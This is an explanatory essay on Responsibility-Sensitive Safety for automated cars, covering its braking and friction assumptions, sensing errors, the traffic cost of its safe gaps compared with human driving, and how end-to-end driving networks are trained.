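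On a slope, gravity pulls a descending car forward and the tyres press less firmly on the road. If f is the coefficient of friction (the largest friction force divided by the force pressing the tyres onto the road), θ the angle of the slope and g the acceleration due to gravity, the best possible braking rate downhill is

b = g (f cos θ − sin θ)

With a friction coefficient of 0.7, a car can brake at about 6.9 m/s² on the flat and 5.9 m/s² down a 10 percent slope. With a coefficient of 0.1, which is plausible for ice, the car cannot slow down at all on the same slope, and no proper response is available.

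A car can't brake as hard in a curve because its tyres must also supply the sideways force that turns it. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), a bend with a radius of 150 metres requires 4.2 m/s² of sideways acceleration. If the tyres can provide 6.9 m/s² in total, about 5.5 m/s² remains for braking, since the two forces act at right angles. Banking can raise or lower that figure.

Koopman and colleagues list many reasons why the follower may brake less well than expected, including overheated or wet brakes, worn tread and cold tyres. The leader may brake better than expected if its owner has fitted stronger brakes or grippier tyres. Some tyre and road combinations have a friction coefficient above 1, so a rigorous proof cannot assume a 1 g (9.8 m/s²) limit on the leader's braking without restricting which tyres people may fit. On a snowy road, the leader could also brake in a cleared wheel track while the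 follower, slightly to one side, is on ice.

In Koopman and colleagues' worked example, both cars travel at 25 m/s, and the follower may accelerate at 0.3 g during its half-second response time. The table gives some of their calculated following distances.

| Braking the follower can count on | Gap if the leader brakes at 1 g at most | Gap if the leader's braking has no upper limit |
|---|---|---|
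| 0.6 g | 40.5 m | 72.4 m |
| 0.3 g | 100.1 m | 131.9 m |
| 0.1 g | 338.2 m | 370.0 m |
| 0.05 g | 695.3 m | 727.2 m |

At this speed, a gap of 40 metres is an ordinary time headway of 1.6 seconds, while a gap of 695 metres is a headway of 28 seconds. A car guaranteed to be safe on every surface it might meet would need to keep the larger gap even on a dry road.

Sometimes even a very large gap does not prevent a collision. Koopman and colleagues describe a steep valley with ice near the bottom. The leading car slides down one side and partway up the other, loses its grip and slides back. The following car, which had left a long gap, reaches the ice and cannot stop either, and the two collide at the bottom. RSS has a rule for cars that move towards each other, but it requires both to brake.

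They also corrected the formula for followers that can brake harder than the leader, a case the original does not cover. If the leader can brake at no more than 0.3 g and the follower at 1 g, the original formula gives a safe distance of zero in the worked example, because the follower needs much less road to stop. But the leader starts to slow down while the follower is still responding, so the cars would touch before the follower's better brakes took effect. The corrected formula gives 1.4 metres. The correction does not refute the published proof, which states its assumption about the braking rates, but someone could easily apply the formula where that assumption fails. An automated car with good brakes behind an old truck might be such a case, if the car's engineers adjusted b_max to the vehicle ahead.

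The response time can also vary. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) covers a car that sends its planning task over a wireless link to a more powerful computer. The link adds a delay that changes with the network. With the values used earlier for two cars at 50 km/h, increasing the response time from 1 to 1.5 seconds raises the safe distance from 41 to more than 58 metres.

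Dehler and colleagues calculate the safe distance separately for remote and onboard planning. If the gap is too short for remote planning but still long enough for the car to switch back to onboard planning and respond, they call the situation "guarded", and the car prepares its own planner to take over. If the gap becomes too short even for that, the car switches back and begins the proper response. They tested the scheme in simulation and on a real car. It corrects the assumption of a fixed response time, provided the delays are known.

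### How far different parameters answer the objection

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They acknowledge that the proof fails if the car ahead brakes harder than b_max, and they would let regulators set different parameters for wet roads, ice and snow. They also limit their claim to "nominal safety", meaning that the car makes the right decisions while its hardware and software work correctly. Failed brakes and software bugs belong to functional safety, which has a separate industry standard, ISO 26262.

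Changing the parameters with the weather is sensible because cars then don't have to keep an icy-road gap on a dry road. But a person or a system must decide which values apply. An average friction value for a kilometre of road is little help if the tyres cross a patch of ice during an emergency stop. The safe distance formula also uses one braking rate for the whole manoeuvre, so a gap that was correct when braking began can prove too short if the surface suddenly changes.

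Koopman and colleagues propose a more systematic version of the same idea. They would divide a car's operational design domain into many small regions, each with strict limits on friction, slope, speed and other conditions. One region might cover driving at 54 to 56 mph on a fairly flat, dry, divided highway, and a much broader one might cover any icy hill. Engineers would prove the rules separately for each region, and the car would switch between regions as its estimate of the conditions changed. It could also switch in advance, for example before a bridge in near-freezing weather.

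The same method could deal with expectations about people. On a street with parked cars, the assumed risk of a child running out could be low in the middle of the night and much higher after a ball rolls into the road, when the car would move to a region that permits only very low speeds.

The proposal confines the uncertainty to whether the car has selected the right region, which is a matter of probability, while the proof inside each region remains exact. Koopman and colleagues prefer this to putting probability distributions into the formulas, which they think could sacrifice much of the benefit of having a proof. They leave the mathematics of switching between regions to future work, and without it nobody can calculate how often the car would rely on a proof for the wrong conditions. The proposal is therefore a better organised form of the reply that parameters should depend on conditions,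 and it still needs evidence about how well cars recognise those conditions.

### Errors in the sensing state

Because the rules act on the sensing state, errors in it affect the guarantee in different ways. If a car following another at 50 km/h overestimates the leader's speed by 1 m/s, the safe distance it calculates with the earlier values is 1.8 metres too short. Engineers who know the likely size of such errors can add a margin, and Hasuo cites several attempts to make the rules tolerate measurement errors in this way.

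An undetected object is a more serious problem. If perception misses a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, the software calculates no acceleration limit for her, and wider margins around other road users do not protect her. Every check passes and the car drives on. The theorem remains true, but it covers only the road users that perception has detected.

Proof is unlikely to close this gap directly. No formula defines which arrangements of pixels contain a pedestrian in the way that one can define a safe distance, so there is no precise statement about the perception network to prove. Hasuo mentions measures that provide warnings rather than guarantees, such as making the system more cautious when a network reports low confidence or when data from different kinds of sensor conflict. Koopman and colleagues add that any series of measurements has some chance of being badly wrong. More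 measurements reduce that chance, but a car that must react within a fraction of a second may not have time to collect enough to reach a failure rate of one in a billion hours.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues introduce their planner by assuming a sensing state that represents the world perfectly. They deal with sensing errors separately, using statistics, and do not claim to have proved anything about what a perception system will detect. Their target is at most one death per billion hours of driving. They claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate sensing against that target, because a sensing failure would require at least two independent subsystems to miss the same object. They accept that recordings are an imperfect test, since a car's actions affect what its cameras record, but they expect to correct for this by modifying the recorded data.

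This division of labour is reasonable because, if the rules are correct, engineers can concentrate their testing on perception instead of driving billions of miles to demonstrate the safety of the planning rules. But the combined guarantee is a probability, and it can be no better than the estimate of how often perception fails dangerously. The 100,000-hour figure also depends on the subsystems failing independently. The statistics cover only sensing errors, not how often a driver ahead brakes harder than b_max or how often the car's own tyres cannot deliver b_min, although either can violate the proof's assumptions just as a missed pedestrian can.

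### Guaranteed safe AI

Some AI researchers want similar guarantees for AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

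RSS supplies the specification most fully, but that specification covers only collisions and includes contestable judgements about responsibility. Its world model contains only equations of motion and limits on how fast each road user may speed up, slow down or turn, with no estimate of what anyone is likely to do. This simplicity is a large part of why the proofs are possible.

Only part of the verifier exists. There are proofs that the rules prevent collisions, some of them machine-checked, and a safety layer can test each command against the rules while the car drives. None of the proofs described here covers a complete car, from its cameras to its tyres.

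Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that such schemes can give strong guarantees about the physical world. He argues that formal verification works on fully specified rules and symbols, and that the natural sciences do not provide a complete set of rules for real environments. He adds that even if they did, software could not obtain accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Nora Ammann (2025), a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal, defends guarantees that hold relative to a world model in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that the model does not have to be perfect to be useful for safety.

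RSS partly supports both of them. The icy valley and the missed pedestrian are examples of what Dickson has in mind, since the proof is valid and the cars still crash. But a follower on a dry, level road with well-measured brakes does benefit from the theorem, even though the model leaves out most of physics. The guarantee is hard to extend to more conditions. In Koopman and colleagues' example, allowing for ice as well as dry road makes the required gap about 17 times as long. Other drivers would not tolerate that gap in ordinary traffic, so a usable car has to assume better conditions most of the time and rely on its sensors to detect when they no longer hold.

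## What the safe-distance rules cost when measured against human driving

Even on a dry road, if a car that keeps the safe distance leaves much more room than human drivers do, they may keep moving into the space ahead of it. The size of this problem depends heavily on the parameter values in the formula.

### The required gap at highway speed

RSS has no official parameter values, and researchers have used several sets. Most of the worked examples so far used the defaults from Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, a note that accompanies the company's open-source RSS software. These defaults are a response time of 1 second, an acceleration of 3.5 m/s², and braking rates of 4 m/s² for the follower and 8 m/s² for the leader. Hasuo quotes a set with the same braking rates but a response time of 0.3 seconds and an acceleration of 2 m/s².

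Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, used a third set of parameters for recordings of German highways: a response time of 0.6 seconds, an acceleration of 5 m/s², and braking rates of 6 and 8 m/s². They chose the follower's braking rate so that the formula would roughly match a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h.

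The table splits the required gap into its parts for two cars that both travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h).

| Part of the gap | Software defaults (ρ = 1 s) | Short response (ρ = 0.3 s) | German highway set (ρ = 0.6 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance at constant speed during the response time | 30.0 m | 9.0 m | 18.0 m |
| Extra room in case the follower is accelerating | 29.5 m | 4.6 m | 16.6 m |
| Extra room because the leader may brake harder | 56.3 m | 56.3 m | 18.8 m |
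| Safe distance | 115.8 m | 69.9 m | 53.4 m |
| Time headway | 3.9 s | 2.3 s | 1.8 s |
| Safe distance if the follower also brakes at 8 m/s² | 45.6 m | 11.4 m | 30.7 m |

Human drivers leave smaller gaps than the rules require. Huang, Zhang and Peng (2018), in *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior*, analysed naturalistic driving data from around Ann Arbor, Michigan. Cameras on 98 cars provided 161,009 stretches of car-following, each more than 50 seconds long. On highways the drivers' average time headway was 1.42 seconds, or about 43 metres at 30 m/s. Three quarters of the drivers averaged 1.60 seconds or less, so even the German set requires more room than most of them left. Intel's defaults require 2.7 times the average gap at 30 m/s. The analysis counted only gaps of up to 90 metres as following, so it would have excluded a car that obeyed those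 defaults at this speed.

Much of the difference comes from the assumption that the leader may brake harder than the follower. If the follower could also count on braking at 8 m/s², the gap under Intel's defaults would fall from 116 to 46 metres, close to the human average. With the values Hasuo quotes, it would fall from 70 to 11 metres. The two braking rates are closer together in the German set, and equalising them would shorten the gap by about two fifths.

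This part of the gap grows with the square of speed, so the required headway gets longer as cars go faster. People leave shorter headways at higher speeds. The Michigan drivers left 2.07 seconds on local roads and 1.42 seconds on highways. At 50 km/h, the values Hasuo quotes require 1.3 seconds and the German set requires 1.5 seconds, both less than people leave on local roads, while Intel's defaults still require 3 seconds. A car using either of the shorter sets would have little trouble following others through a city and would be at a disadvantage mainly on highways.

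### How sensitive the gap is to each value

Intel took its braking rates from a rule of thumb in German driving schools, but it notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s². Allowing for a lead car that brakes this hard would increase the required gap at 30 m/s from 116 to 135 metres. Intel also warns that a car cannot take part in dense traffic if the braking rates assumed for the lead and following cars differ too much. Raising the lead car's rate to cover more of the cars on the road therefore makes the rule less practical in dense traffic.

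With Intel's defaults at 30 m/s, halving the response time shortens the gap by about 31 metres, and assuming that the follower never accelerates shortens it by about 30. Raising the follower's guaranteed braking from 4 to 6 m/s² shortens it the most, by 47 metres, but passengers would notice. Huang and colleagues calculated, for each driver, the braking rate that the driver exceeded only 2.5 percent of the time. On highways, this rate averaged 2.8 m/s². A proper response of 4 m/s² is already harder than almost all ordinary braking, and 6 m/s² is close to an emergency stop.

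The acceleration value looks easier to reduce. The corresponding limit for acceleration on highways was 0.72 m/s², about a fifth of Intel's default. With that value, the gap would be 92 metres. Intel also considered dropping the term whenever no acceleration was planned, but decided against it because the software would have to account for every acceleration, including unintended ones such as rolling down a slope. Also, if regulators adopted the formula as a rule of the road, the distance would apply whether or not acceleration was planned.

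Intel does suggest the smaller change of assuming that a car will not accelerate beyond the speed limit. In its example, two cars drive at 50 km/h with a response time of 2 seconds. An assumed acceleration of 4 m/s² doubles the safe distance from about 40 to 80 metres, while the German rule of thumb gives 25. If the speed limit is also 50 km/h, the change brings the distance back to 40 metres. This depends on the car's software reliably enforcing the limit, which is much easier to guarantee than the condition of another car's brakes.

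### What faster reactions can achieve

The most favourable evidence comes from Althoff and Lösch, in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*. They used video recordings from NGSIM, a US programme that collected data for traffic simulation. The recordings cover 2,442 vehicles on Lankershim Boulevard and 6,101 on US Highway 101, both in Los Angeles, on two mornings in June 2005. Althoff and Lösch left each vehicle's movements as recorded, changed only the assumed reaction time, from 2 seconds for a person to 0.3 seconds for a machine, and counted how often the gap was unsafe.

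| Share of unsafe gaps | Boulevard, 2 s | Boulevard, 0.3 s | Highway, 2 s | Highway, 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While following in a lane | 51.6% | 3.3% | 61.0% | 1.1% |
| Just before another vehicle moves in | 23.6% | 0.9% | 28.9% | 0.0% |
| Just after another vehicle has moved in | 48.3% | 10.6% | 78.6% | 14.1% |

The result is nearly the same whether the automated car reacts in 0.2 or 0.4 seconds. Althoff and Lösch conclude that automated cars can keep a safe distance and still fit in well with human traffic.

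Unlike RSS, however, their formula gives both cars the same braking rate, 8 m/s², and assumes that the follower holds its speed until it brakes. The safe headway between cars at equal speed is therefore the reaction time. At 30 m/s, a machine that reacts in 0.3 seconds needs a gap of only 9 metres. The RSS values that Hasuo quotes require 70 metres with the same reaction time.

Althoff and Lösch justify assuming equal braking by arguing that different tyres grip the same road almost equally well. That is reasonable for new tyres but does not account for worn tread and overheated brakes, both of which are on Koopman and colleagues' list. If the follower could brake at only 7 m/s² while the leader braked at 8, the gap at 30 m/s would need to be 8 metres longer, almost double. The study is good evidence that quick reactions greatly shorten the gap needed between cars with similar brakes. A car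 that uses the published RSS braking rates would miss most of that benefit.

The real improvement is probably larger than the table shows, because Althoff and Lösch counted only gaps of up to five times the safe distance. For two cars at 15 m/s, that limit is 150 metres with the human reaction time but only 22.5 metres with the machine's, so the machine's percentages leave out many long, safe gaps.

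Human gaps are a doubtful standard. Reimann and colleagues applied their German set to highD, a collection of drone recordings of German highways, to find dangerous situations of the types listed in ISO 34502, a standard for testing automated cars. In 99,656 pairs of vehicles, the lengthwise and sideways distances were both unsafe at some point. This is a count, not a rate, but it shows that people often break a rule that matches their own country's driving advice. The German insurers' accident researchers (UDV) began their study *Distance-related behaviour on motorways* partly because accidents caused by insufficient distance were increasing. A formula tuned to the average human gap would permit some of the driving that causes those accidents.

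### Relaxed and recalibrated versions

Several researchers have tried to shorten the RSS gap without losing its benefit. In *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022) extracted 6,146 car-following episodes, 223 of them near-crashes, from naturalistic driving data on Shanghai freeways. They compared the original formula with a modified one. The modified formula replaces the maximum acceleration with the car's own acceleration a moment earlier, if that was positive, and adds a fixed gap for cars at a standstill.

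Hassanin and colleagues built each version of the formula into two common controllers: the intelligent driver model, which calculates acceleration from speed and gap, and model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a short plan. With the modified formula, the simulated cars drove faster on average, left smaller gaps and accelerated more comfortably. But the change also made their acceleration less stable, so the researchers had to adapt both controllers.

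To assess safety, the researchers compared the simulated cars with the human drivers in the near-crashes. RSS reduced the severity of at least 80 percent of these events. An earlier conference version, *Performance and Safety Evaluation of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Freeway Car-Following Scenarios* (Hassanin, Wang and Wu, 2021), reported 88 percent. The researchers also measured time to collision, which is how long two cars would take to collide if they kept their current speeds. In most of the near-crashes, the lowest time to collision rose on average from 1.53 to 3.44 seconds with the intelligent driver model, and from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds with model predictive control.

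These are large improvements, but near-crashes are by definition moments when the human driver did badly, and almost any attentive controller with a longer gap would have done better. The relaxed formula kept much of the benefit, which is the more useful finding, but it probably still requires too long a gap for highways. With Intel's defaults, a car at a steady 30 m/s would need 86 metres instead of 116, plus the standstill gap. That is still twice the human average, because the modification does not change the braking rates. The modification also weakens the guarantee, unless other software stops the planner from accelerating just as the car ahead brakes.

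Chai, Zeng and colleagues (2020) had tried a similar idea in adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. In simulations where the car ahead braked suddenly, they compared the original threshold for RSS to intervene with one that accounted for the following car's planned actions. The new threshold was about as safe in most of the risky scenarios and let the car follow more efficiently.

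Others have kept the formula and looked for better parameter values. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (Huang, Elli and colleagues, 2021) uses optimisation to derive the values from naturalistic driving data and evaluates the result on driving in Los Angeles. The method checks the values against both safe and dangerous episodes, so it does not need many recorded crashes. IAM's *Naturalistic Driving Behavior*, an Arizona project to which Mobileye contributes, is looking for representative values in existing US data. *A Parameter Analysis on RSS in Overtaking Situations on German Highways* (Königshof, Oboril and colleagues, 2022) examines the parameters in overtaking, where the lengthwise and sideways limits apply together.

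Recordings of ordinary driving can show how quickly people usually accelerate or how much they weave within a lane, but they are less useful for calibrating the leader's maximum braking because they contain very few full emergency stops. Suppose a calibration set that maximum at 5 m/s² and left Intel's other defaults unchanged. At 30 m/s the follower would then keep a distance of 82 metres, which would be 34 metres too short in the worst case if the leader braked at 8 m/s². The formula would fit everyday traffic much better, but the proof would no longer cover the emergency braking that the safe distance is meant to handle.

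### Lane changes and merging

The sideways limits are even tighter. In Intel's example, cars 2 metres wide drive in the middle of lanes 3 metres wide, which leaves half a metre between each car and the lane line. Since the software cannot detect whether a person is driving the other car, it uses a human response time of 2 seconds for that car. Each car's worst-case drift has to fit into that half metre. Intel calculates that if the same limit applied to sideways acceleration and braking, it would have to be below 0.1 m/s², and a lane change would take almost 8 seconds.

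Intel therefore chose 0.2 m/s² for sideways acceleration and 0.8 m/s² for sideways braking. With these values, a car moves 0.4 metres sideways during the response time and another 0.1 metres while it stops drifting. This uses up the whole half metre before any margin for weaving is added.

Ordinary lane changes appear to exceed this limit. Huang and colleagues found that a car's heading changed by at most 0.6 degrees per second in an average highway lane change, and by 1.4 degrees per second on local roads. At 30 m/s, 0.6 degrees per second corresponds to a sideways acceleration of roughly 0.3 m/s². If every driver responded within 1 second, the limit for the same half metre would rise to almost 0.6 m/s².

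Reimann and colleagues allow sideways acceleration of 1.5 m/s² with a response time of 0.6 seconds. This looser limit permits brisk lane changes, but it also means that two cars holding their lanes would need 1.08 metres between them. Intel's example leaves only 1 metre, so cars driving normally side by side would count as too close sideways. Because they are also too close lengthwise, the situation would count as dangerous.

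The lengthwise rule creates a larger difficulty because a merging car needs a safe distance both in front and behind. At 30 m/s, with Intel's human response time of 2 seconds, the safe distance behind is 182 metres. Adding the 116 metres in front and the length of the car brings the space needed to about 300 metres. With the values Hasuo quotes for both cars, the merging car needs about 144 metres, and with the German set about 111.

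Drivers who follow one another at an average of 43 metres rarely leave the space RSS requires for a merge in dense traffic. A merging car needs less room if it is travelling faster than the car behind it, but cars joining from a slip road are often slower. The designers of RSS rejected any rule that would stop cars from changing lanes in dense traffic, but Intel's default settings come close to doing that.

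Mobileye, by contrast, says in its white paper that an automated car without priority can merge in an assertive and "human-like" way while assigning blame conservatively, "with no need to trade-off one for the other". The formulas permit this only if the parameter values are much closer to human behaviour than Intel's defaults. Using such values is a trade-off, because it gives up protection against harder braking or slower reactions.

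Following at human distances would not keep other drivers from cutting in front of an automated car. Althoff and Lösch found that people do not wait for long gaps. On the highway, 29 percent of the gaps that drivers moved into were already unsafe for a person with a 2-second reaction time. The usual worry about long gaps is that they invite other drivers in and make the automated car fall back again and again. Althoff and Lösch suggest that the car should start to slow as soon as it detects a merge, but they consider full braking unreasonable if its only purpose is to restore the gap at once.

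Researchers have not measured well how many more cut-ins a longer gap attracts. Althoff and Lösch replayed recorded traffic, so no driver could react to a different gap. Huang and colleagues counted 422,249 cut-ins, about 79 percent of them on local roads, but all of them happened in front of human drivers who left ordinary gaps. A proper test would put cars with different RSS settings into the same traffic and compare how often other drivers cut in.

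### Throughput and the *Vision Zero* claim

*Vision Zero* asks in its full title whether accidents can be eliminated "without compromising traffic throughput", the number of vehicles a road can carry in a given time, and its answer is close to yes. Sweden's policy of the same name relies partly on measures such as speed bumps. The paper notes that slowing cars from 50 to 30 km/h increases travel time by 66 percent, whereas driver-assistance systems can prevent crashes without slowing everyone down.

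The paper proposes applying RSS to cars that people drive. Existing emergency braking systems wait until a collision is only a second or two away, so they don't react to short gaps between cars at similar speeds. A car travelling at 36 km/h could be 3 centimetres behind a slightly slower one without triggering the system, because the gap would be closing too slowly. The proposed system would brake as soon as the gap became unsafe, and would increase the braking force gradually to avoid jolting the driver. The paper estimates that this system could eliminate roughly 99 percent of front-to-rear crashes. It cites a study in which cars with collision warning and emergency braking had 64 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes with injuries.

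The paper contains no traffic measurement or simulation to support the claim about throughput, and it does not specify the braking values. Suppose the system may brake at up to 4 m/s², builds up to that rate over 1 second, and must allow for the leader braking at 8 m/s². At 30 m/s, the paper's formula then requires a gap of 71 metres, even without an allowance for the system's own reaction time. A driver following at the Michigan average of 43 metres would feel the car slow down until the gap had grown by two thirds. The paper predicts that most drivers would not mind mild interventions, but with these values they would experience one almost every time they followed another car on a highway.

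In a full lane of 4.5-metre cars driving at a steady 30 m/s, about 2,300 cars pass each hour at the average human headway. If every car instead keeps exactly the required gap, the flow falls to about 1,870 with the German set, about 1,450 with the values Hasuo quotes and about 900 with Intel's defaults. If the follower can brake as hard as the leader, Intel's other defaults allow about 2,150 cars an hour, slightly fewer than with human drivers. The claim in *Vision Zero* is plausible under that condition, but it fails on a busy highway with the published braking rates.

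Throughput also depends on disruptions to steady flow. Traffic jams often grow because each driver brakes a little harder than the one ahead, and longer gaps can damp this effect. Fewer crashes would also mean fewer blocked lanes. These benefits might recover some of the lost capacity, but they are unlikely to make up for the loss under Intel's defaults, which would cut capacity by more than half.

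### Journey time and what Waymo's cars do

A longer gap delays a single car very little. A car that follows at 116 metres instead of 43 arrives 2.4 seconds later. If another driver moves in front and stays there, the car falls back by one more gap and a car's length, and loses about 4 seconds with Intel's defaults or 1.6 seconds at the human average. Twenty such cut-ins would delay it by 80 seconds instead of 31. Passengers would hardly notice this delay on a long trip, but they might notice the repeated braking.

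Obeying speed limits probably causes more delay. Huang and colleagues found that highway traffic around Ann Arbor moved well above the posted limits, especially where the limits were low. A car that drives 50 kilometres at 100 km/h while others do 110 arrives almost three minutes after them. RSS does not require this delay, which would occur with any safety model if the carmaker insisted on legal speeds. Waiting to merge, or missing an exit because no gap is large enough, could cause a longer delay than either, but none of these studies measures it.

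*Autonomous Vehicle's Impact on Traffic* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence about how a commercial developer handles the balance. It uses recordings that Waymo released from San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View to compare 196 cases in which a Waymo car followed a human driver with 1,032 in which one human followed another. Curves fitted to the data imply a median headway of about 3.5 seconds for Waymo and 2.7 seconds for people. Both are long because headways grow at low speeds and most of the recordings come from city streets. In stopped traffic, the distance from the front of the following car to the front of the car ahead was 10 metres for Waymo and 7.9 metres for people.

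Waymo's cars also took longer than human drivers to adjust their speed when traffic changed, averaging 2.42 seconds against 1.80. The 2.42 seconds isn't comparable to the 0.3 seconds that Althoff and Lösch assumed, because Hu and colleagues measured responses to ordinary speed changes, and they infer that the delay was deliberate. The same car may be able to react to an emergency in a fraction of a second. Quick reactions make short gaps possible, but a developer can still choose longer ones.

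Hu and colleagues conclude that Waymo achieved safety "at the cost of traffic efficiency". They also found that its cars were less likely than human drivers to amplify changes in the speed of the car ahead, which would help traffic flow. The recordings show how the cars behaved but not which rules their planner used, so they are evidence about cautious following in general.

They weaken the argument that a car must drive as closely as people do to be commercially viable. Waymo later expanded its driverless service, and a robotaxi passenger in a city has little reason to care about an extra second of headway. A private buyer who commutes on a crowded highway might care more, since other drivers would keep cutting in. Waymo's recordings provide little evidence about that case, because only 3.5 percent of them come from freeways and each lasts only 20 seconds.

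## How end-to-end driving works and the case for it

A planner trained on recordings of human driving needs no values for response time or maximum braking. If the recorded drivers follow 1.4 seconds behind the car ahead on highways, as the Michigan drivers did, the planner will tend to do the same, and it will merge into gaps of the size they accepted. End-to-end training avoids the main practical drawback of RSS, but the planner also copies the unsafe gaps that people leave.

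### From camera images to a path

*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a paper from NVIDIA, describes a deliberately simple network. Three cameras facing forward, left and right provide images of 734 by 270 pixels. An image encoder reduces each image to a single list of numbers. The network then merges the three lists by cross-attention, a calculation that weighs how relevant each part of one input is to another. The result is a shared representation of the scene, in which no number has an assigned meaning such as "pedestrian" or "lane".

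The network also needs the car's route, because the car might turn or go straight at the same junction. It receives the next manoeuvre, the distance to it and the angle of any turn. It also receives the car's speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). A decoder turns all this into 15 points that mark where the car should be every fifth of a second for the next three seconds. In NVIDIA's simulator, a conventional, rule-based controller then converts the points into steering and braking.

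During training, the recording supplies the right answer, which is the path the human driver took. A simple loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is the average squared distance between the two paths:

L = (1/15) Σ |p_t − p*_t|²

Here p_t is the network's point for time t and p*_t is the recorded one. Suppose a recorded driver is passing a parked van at 50 km/h when she notices someone's shoulder behind it and brakes. In two seconds she covers 24 metres, while the network's path, at constant speed, covers 28. The four-metre error raises the loss, and training adjusts the network so that its path in such scenes is a little shorter.

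### How the error crosses the old interfaces

The adjustment relies on gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if one of the network's internal values changed slightly. If θ stands for the encoder's adjustable values and F for the shared representation, the chain rule of calculus gives

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂p · ∂p/∂F · ∂F/∂θ

The first factor describes how the loss depends on the path, the second how the path depends on the representation, and the third how the representation depends on the encoder. Their product shows how to change the way the encoder processes images to improve the path.

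In a modular stack, this chain usually breaks at the sensing state. Suppose perception lists a pedestrian only if its confidence exceeds 0.5. Raising the confidence from 0.30 to 0.31 leaves the list, and therefore the path, unchanged, so the gradient is zero. The late braking at the van gives the perception network no information about how to improve, so engineers have to retrain it separately, on its own objective. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, wrote of end-to-end driving that "the gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs," in a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*.

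The network still discards information. NVIDIA's encoder compresses each image of almost 200,000 pixels into one list of numbers and loses much of the detail. But training determines which details the network keeps, based on how they affect the path.

### Direct control, intermediate outputs and language

The most direct design, used by PilotNet, turns camera images straight into steering commands and requires very little engineering. But its output is hard to check, because the same steering command has different consequences at different speeds. Guan and colleagues describe how researchers moved towards systems that output a path, which a program can test against road edges and other road users before the car follows it.

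UniAD is an example of a network with intermediate perception outputs. It builds a top-down representation of the scene from several cameras' images. Its perception and prediction parts each have their own training signal, so the network gets more guidance than it would from the driving path alone. But the parts pass learned features to one another, and the planning error can still reach the earlier layers.

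Guan and colleagues distinguish intermediate outputs that engineers use only in training from those that remain available while the car drives. For RSS, this distinction matters more than whether a system is end-to-end, because a safety layer can use only the second kind.

The vision-language-action models of 2025 and 2026, such as the one NVIDIA introduced in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), add written reasoning. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how a vision-language model receives images from several cameras, the car's recent movement and a text prompt. The model then writes a "Chain-of-Causation", a short text that links a driving decision to its causes, for instance that the car should slow down because someone is stepping out from behind a van. A second network, the action expert, produces the path.

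The action expert starts from random noise and turns it into a path. During training, engineers mix a recorded action a with noise ε in varying proportions:

z_t = (1 − t) ε + t a

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the recorded action. The network learns to output the direction from noise to action, a − ε. In the car, it starts from noise and follows the learned directions step by step until it reaches a usable path. Different starting noise can lead to different paths, which is useful when several are acceptable. If half the recorded drivers passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network trained with the simple squared loss would tend to average the two and steer straight at the obstacle.

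The action expert uses the vision-language model's internal data for both the images and the text. The path can therefore depend on visual details that are not in the text, and this design does not guarantee that the car does what the text describes. Guan and colleagues list such mismatches and delay among the risks of these models. Generating the text takes time, and *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) identifies the reasoning stage as the main bottleneck, followed by path generation.

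### Why small mistakes grow

All these networks learn largely from situations that human drivers got into. Competent drivers rarely drift half a metre towards a kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. If the network's own small errors take the car there, its next output is less reliable, and the car may drift further. Guan and colleagues describe how such errors can compound until the car leaves its route or crashes.

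Suppose a planner makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong. If it always recovers at once, it makes an average of 0.06 wrong decisions a minute. If a mistake instead makes every later decision in that minute wrong, the average is about 18, or 300 times as many. In that worst case, doubling the length of the drive roughly quadruples the number of wrong decisions. Real planners fall somewhere between these extremes. In the RSS proof, each correct response leaves the car in a position from which another correct response is possible, which imitation does not guarantee.

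A network can also imitate people well by relying on the wrong cues. The blogger qwagrox describes a network that learns to brake when the brake lights ahead come on, although the driver in the recording was braking for a red traffic light. Such a network might fail to brake at a red light when there is no car ahead. NVIDIA's researchers left the car's past movement out of their network's input because it can predict the future path too easily. A car that has been slowing down for a second will usually keep slowing down, so a network could score well on recordings while making little use of the images.

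### Training a planner to recover

The most direct remedy is to add the missing situations to the training data. ChauffeurNet, a 2019 system, trained on artificially disturbed recordings that showed the network how to recover. Another method, Learning by Cheating, first trains a teacher that is given the true positions of everything in a simulation, then trains a camera-based network to copy it. The teacher can generate a lot of training data, but it may react to things the cameras can't detect. If it brakes for a pedestrian who is still hidden behind the van, the network receives an example of braking for no visible reason.

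Reinforcement learning trains the planner on the results of its own actions. If the planner drifts towards the kerb, it has to continue from the new position, and training rewards it for recovering. Guan and colleagues consider this most useful as an addition to imitation. However, someone has to define the reward, which is part of the problem that imitation was supposed to avoid. A penalty for collisions is easy to write, but on its own it does not distinguish a careful pass from a near miss. A formal safety model such as RSS could help to make that distinction during training, even in a car that has no safety layer.

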